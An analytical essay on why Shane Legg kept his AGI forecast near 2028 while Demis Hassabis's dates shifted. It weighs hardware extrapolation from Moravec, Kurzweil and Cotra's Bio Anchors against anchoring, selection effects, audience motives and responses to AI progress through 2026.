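Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) starts with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected a computer costing about $1,000 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

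Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In the 1999 book that Legg read, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result was 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020.

A 200-fold disagreement amounts to fewer than eight doublings. In the late 1990s computing power was doubling about every year, so the two estimates led to dates less than eight years apart. The method's main attraction is that even a poor estimate of the brain's computing power gives a fairly stable date for the hardware.

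The hardware trend roughly held. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the same method, wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and that computing power might grow a thousandfold in ten years; it grew about 300-fold. In late 2022, $1,000 of the best gaming cards could do about 5 × 10^13 calculations a second in 32-bit arithmetic, half of Moravec's target with most of the decade left. Kurzweil's target was still almost 400 times higher, or about 50 times higher if the cards' speed is measured in 8-bit arithmetic.

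If Legg's date came from this method, it should have moved when his view of the hardware changed. Moravec's date did, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| When | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built in an Apollo-scale project | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
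| 1988 | 10^13 | A personal computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2009 | – | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

The early dates slipped because nobody paid for the projects. The last one slipped because Moravec thought prices were falling more slowly. But Grace (2015) found no evidence of a slowdown and thought hardware prices still fitted Moravec's earlier estimates.

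Legg also changed his mind about the trend in 2009, but in the other direction. He had doubted Kurzweil's claim that the growth of computing power was itself speeding up. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that he now saw some evidence of this acceleration, though he didn't expect it to last much longer. His most likely year stayed at 2025, which was reasonable because he now saw algorithms as the main obstacle. So the hardware trend wasn't what kept his date in place.

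### Whether hardware can give a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks this method can't date AGI at all. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they use calculations just as differently.

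The available computing power will eventually exceed what AGI requires, but to predict when, a forecaster would need to know how much it requires. That amount falls as researchers learn more about designing AGI, and nobody can say how fast. Projecting the available power is therefore not enough to give a date.

Carl Shulman, who had criticised Legg's narrow range in 2009, replied in the comments that computing power still deserved the most weight in a forecast. It had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and he thought hardware explained more of AI's past progress. Chess results from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, partly support this. Winning the 1995 computer chess championship would have been about 50 times cheaper with modern software and well over 1,000 times cheaper with modern hardware. But old software could hardly reach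 the 2015 standard of play on any hardware, so by that measure software mattered more.

Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec as expecting human-level AI in about 2010. The writer Gwern Branwen said Moravec had predicted only when the hardware would become cheap, and that researchers would then need time to use it. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's 1988 book and found a forecast that personal computers would have brain-like power in 40 years, which would be 2028. Legg gave the same year, but Moravec's forecast was only for the hardware.

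Yudkowsky's main target was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, a much more elaborate version of the method. It gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*. Holden Karnofsky, a head of the foundation where Cotra worked, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* as a rough upper limit on how long such AI would take. He argued that once developers can afford to build it by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. This is a reasonable answer if brute force works, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would.

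In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander checked the report's inputs. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she expected better algorithms to make computing about 30 percent more effective each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Overall, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, while her model implied about 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. A later version of the model had put AGI in 2043, and with the corrected inputs it gives 2030.

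Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date depended on something forecasters knew little about, though Alexander doubts that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The correction also limits how much credit Legg can take for extrapolating the trend. The same kind of model gives 2030 or 2043 depending mainly on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which Legg published no figure. Growing computing power made the 2020s a sensible guess, but it gave him no reason to prefer 2028 to 2043.

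### Staying near a published number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one already has in mind. In an experiment they reported in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

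A forecaster's own earlier number is a better starting point than a number from a wheel, but people can still rely on it too much. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgement or to make rare, large changes. Revising too little is a common mistake but not a universal one, as Augenblick and Rabin had found that forecasters' beliefs moved too much on average.

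Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and that people who forecast human-level AI almost never do. Legg reviewed his forecast every year, but he couldn't learn from those reviews whether 2028 was right.

Legg kept the number 2028 while its meaning changed, as an anchored forecaster would. It was first his mean, then his even-odds year, and then his date for minimal AGI. In December 2011 he wrote that he had "decided to once again leave" the prediction unchanged, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that he started from the old figure and looked for a reason to change it.

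Interviewers may have strengthened the habit. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Patel read Legg's 2011 forecast aloud and asked how he had made such an accurate estimate. Legg therefore heard the number just before he gave his 2023 forecast, as with the wheel.

But he reconsidered the forecast at least twice in its early years. He added a mean in 2009, and in 2011 he moved the end of his range to a later year.

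Anchoring doesn't explain Hassabis's forecasts well, because his range became longer in 2025 and shorter in 2026. His closest thing to an anchor is 2030, the end of the 20-year mission, and in October he moved to an earlier date.

### Which forecasts people remember

Suppose that in 2010, 50 people with no special insight each named a different year from 2016 to 2065 for human-level AI. By the end of 2026, 11 of them would have been wrong and mostly forgotten. The four who had named 2027 to 2030 would look impressive, and journalists might interview them about their forecasts.

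Real forecasts varied almost as widely. For Armstrong and Sotala's study, researchers collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates were often 50 years apart. With such a wide spread, somebody was likely to name a year close to 2028, whether or not anyone could foresee when human-level AI would arrive.

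The one pattern in the dates was that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. A popular explanation is that this is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too late for anyone to check the date during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, when it might save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

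The paper's claim that experts predicted no differently from non-experts came from an error, so it isn't evidence against Legg. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that there had been a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. The count of 34 in 95 doesn't depend on who was an expert, so the error doesn't affect it.

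The resemblance to failed predictions is based on only 15 of them, but it is still a reason to be cautious about any new forecast that puts human-level AI about 20 years away.

The 20-year habit might explain how Legg chose his date. The year 2025 was 26 years away in 1999, just outside the popular range, and 24 years away in 2001. But the habit can't explain why he kept the date, because a forecaster with that habit would have moved it every year. By September 2026, Legg's date of 2028 was about two years away.

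If people remember Legg partly because his date still looks possible, we should find others who gave similar dates but get less credit, and we do. Few people now mention Tim Tyler, whose 2008 estimate matched Legg's. Kurzweil, who is much better known, has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. So Legg's date isn't as rare as it looks when quoted alone. But selection affects only how impressed we should be, and doesn't explain why Legg repeated the forecast.

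A similar selection can happen within one person's statements. Hassabis and his interviewers often mention the 20-year mission, which fits his recent dates, but they rarely mention the "many decades" of his 2015 lecture.

### What audiences wanted to hear

In DeepMind's early years, an interest in AGI could be bad for a career. Legg told Patel that the company's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his prospects. He had already published on AGI safety. If even he was worried, a chief executive who had to recruit academics had reason to avoid startling dates.

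This may have affected what Hassabis said in 2015. "Many decades away" was a reassuring answer for a general audience, but he has never said that he gave a later date to reassure people, and he may simply have believed it.

The evidence is better for 2026, because Hassabis admitted to choosing provocative words. He also told Axios that he wanted safety work to speed up, and called it a good moment to "strike while the iron is hot" as the US government considered requiring tests of new models before release. These remarks were about his wording and policy aims, so it is a further inference that the same motive influenced his dates.

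If Hassabis adjusted his date to the audience, he should have given different audiences different dates at about the same time. In May 2026, he gave both Stanford students and Axios readers a date of roughly 2030. At Davos in January, he gave the political and business leaders he most wanted to alarm a 50% chance by 2030, but later in the same session he said "five to ten years". Neither case much supports this explanation, although he could have chosen a consistent message for everyone.

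Legg's choice of date had even less to do with his audiences. He was telling people 2025 before DeepMind existed, when the forecast was more likely to hurt his reputation than help it. He has since become known for his consistency, which gives him some reason not to change the date now.

### Whether the results moved them

If Hassabis was responding to evidence, his dates should have come closer after unexpectedly good results, and they mostly did.

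| Change in his forecast | Results in between | How well they explain it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 to May 2023: from many decades to possibly within ten years | AlphaGo, AlphaFold, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Well, but over a long gap |
| January to June 2025: from three to five years to five to ten | Better reasoning models | Badly, because the date moved later |
| January to May 2026: from five to ten years to about 2030 | Useful AI agents | Well, and he gave this reason |
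| May to October 2026: from about 2030 to two to three years | GPT-6 Astra and much better scores on unfamiliar games | Plausibly, but he named no result |

Because of the long gap in his forecasts before 2023, it is unclear which results changed his mind. A forecast from 2018 would help, since AlphaGo had won by then but large language models had not yet taken off. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't explain his October forecast, because it didn't come until November.

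In May 2026 he told Axios, "We can see agents really happening now", and imagined how useful they would be in another year. He also called Anthropic's model Mythos, which had caught governments and businesses unprepared, a "good warning shot". Progress in agents is a reason to expect AGI sooner, while the warning shot is a reason for the public to prepare even if AGI is 15 years away. Because he gave both reasons in the same interview, it is hard to separate evidence from persuasion in his 2026 forecasts.

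A period of disappointing results would help distinguish these explanations. If progress stalled and Hassabis still said AGI was two to three years away, persuasion would be the better explanation. The closest to a test so far came in the first half of 2025, when AI improved and he gave a later date. Someone trying to alarm people wouldn't have done that, and neither would someone simply following the results. He may have been speaking loosely, or thinking about a harder version of AGI. Overall, the best explanation is that he really changed his mind, but this applies mainly to the large change by 2023 and the change in the spring of 2026.

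Legg saw the same results at the same company. As the years passed without AGI, he needed encouraging evidence just to stay at 50 percent, so the progress that moved Hassabis's date could have kept Legg's in place. The good news would have had to balance the lost time in 2023, in 2025 and again in September 2026, but only roughly, because people use "50 percent" for anything from about 40 to 60.

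Still, if the progress of 2026 had surprised Legg as much as it seems to have surprised Hassabis, Legg should have raised his probability or moved his even-odds year closer. He had done neither by September. He may have expected that much progress, or he may have been repeating a familiar number. The growth of computing power and data explains fairly well why he looked to the 2020s, but anchoring explains why he stayed at 2028 at least as well as fresh evidence does.

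If Legg had also given his chance of minimal AGI by 2035 in each interview, readers could see whether that estimate changed in response to events while his estimate for 2028 stayed the same. That would help to decide between these explanations.
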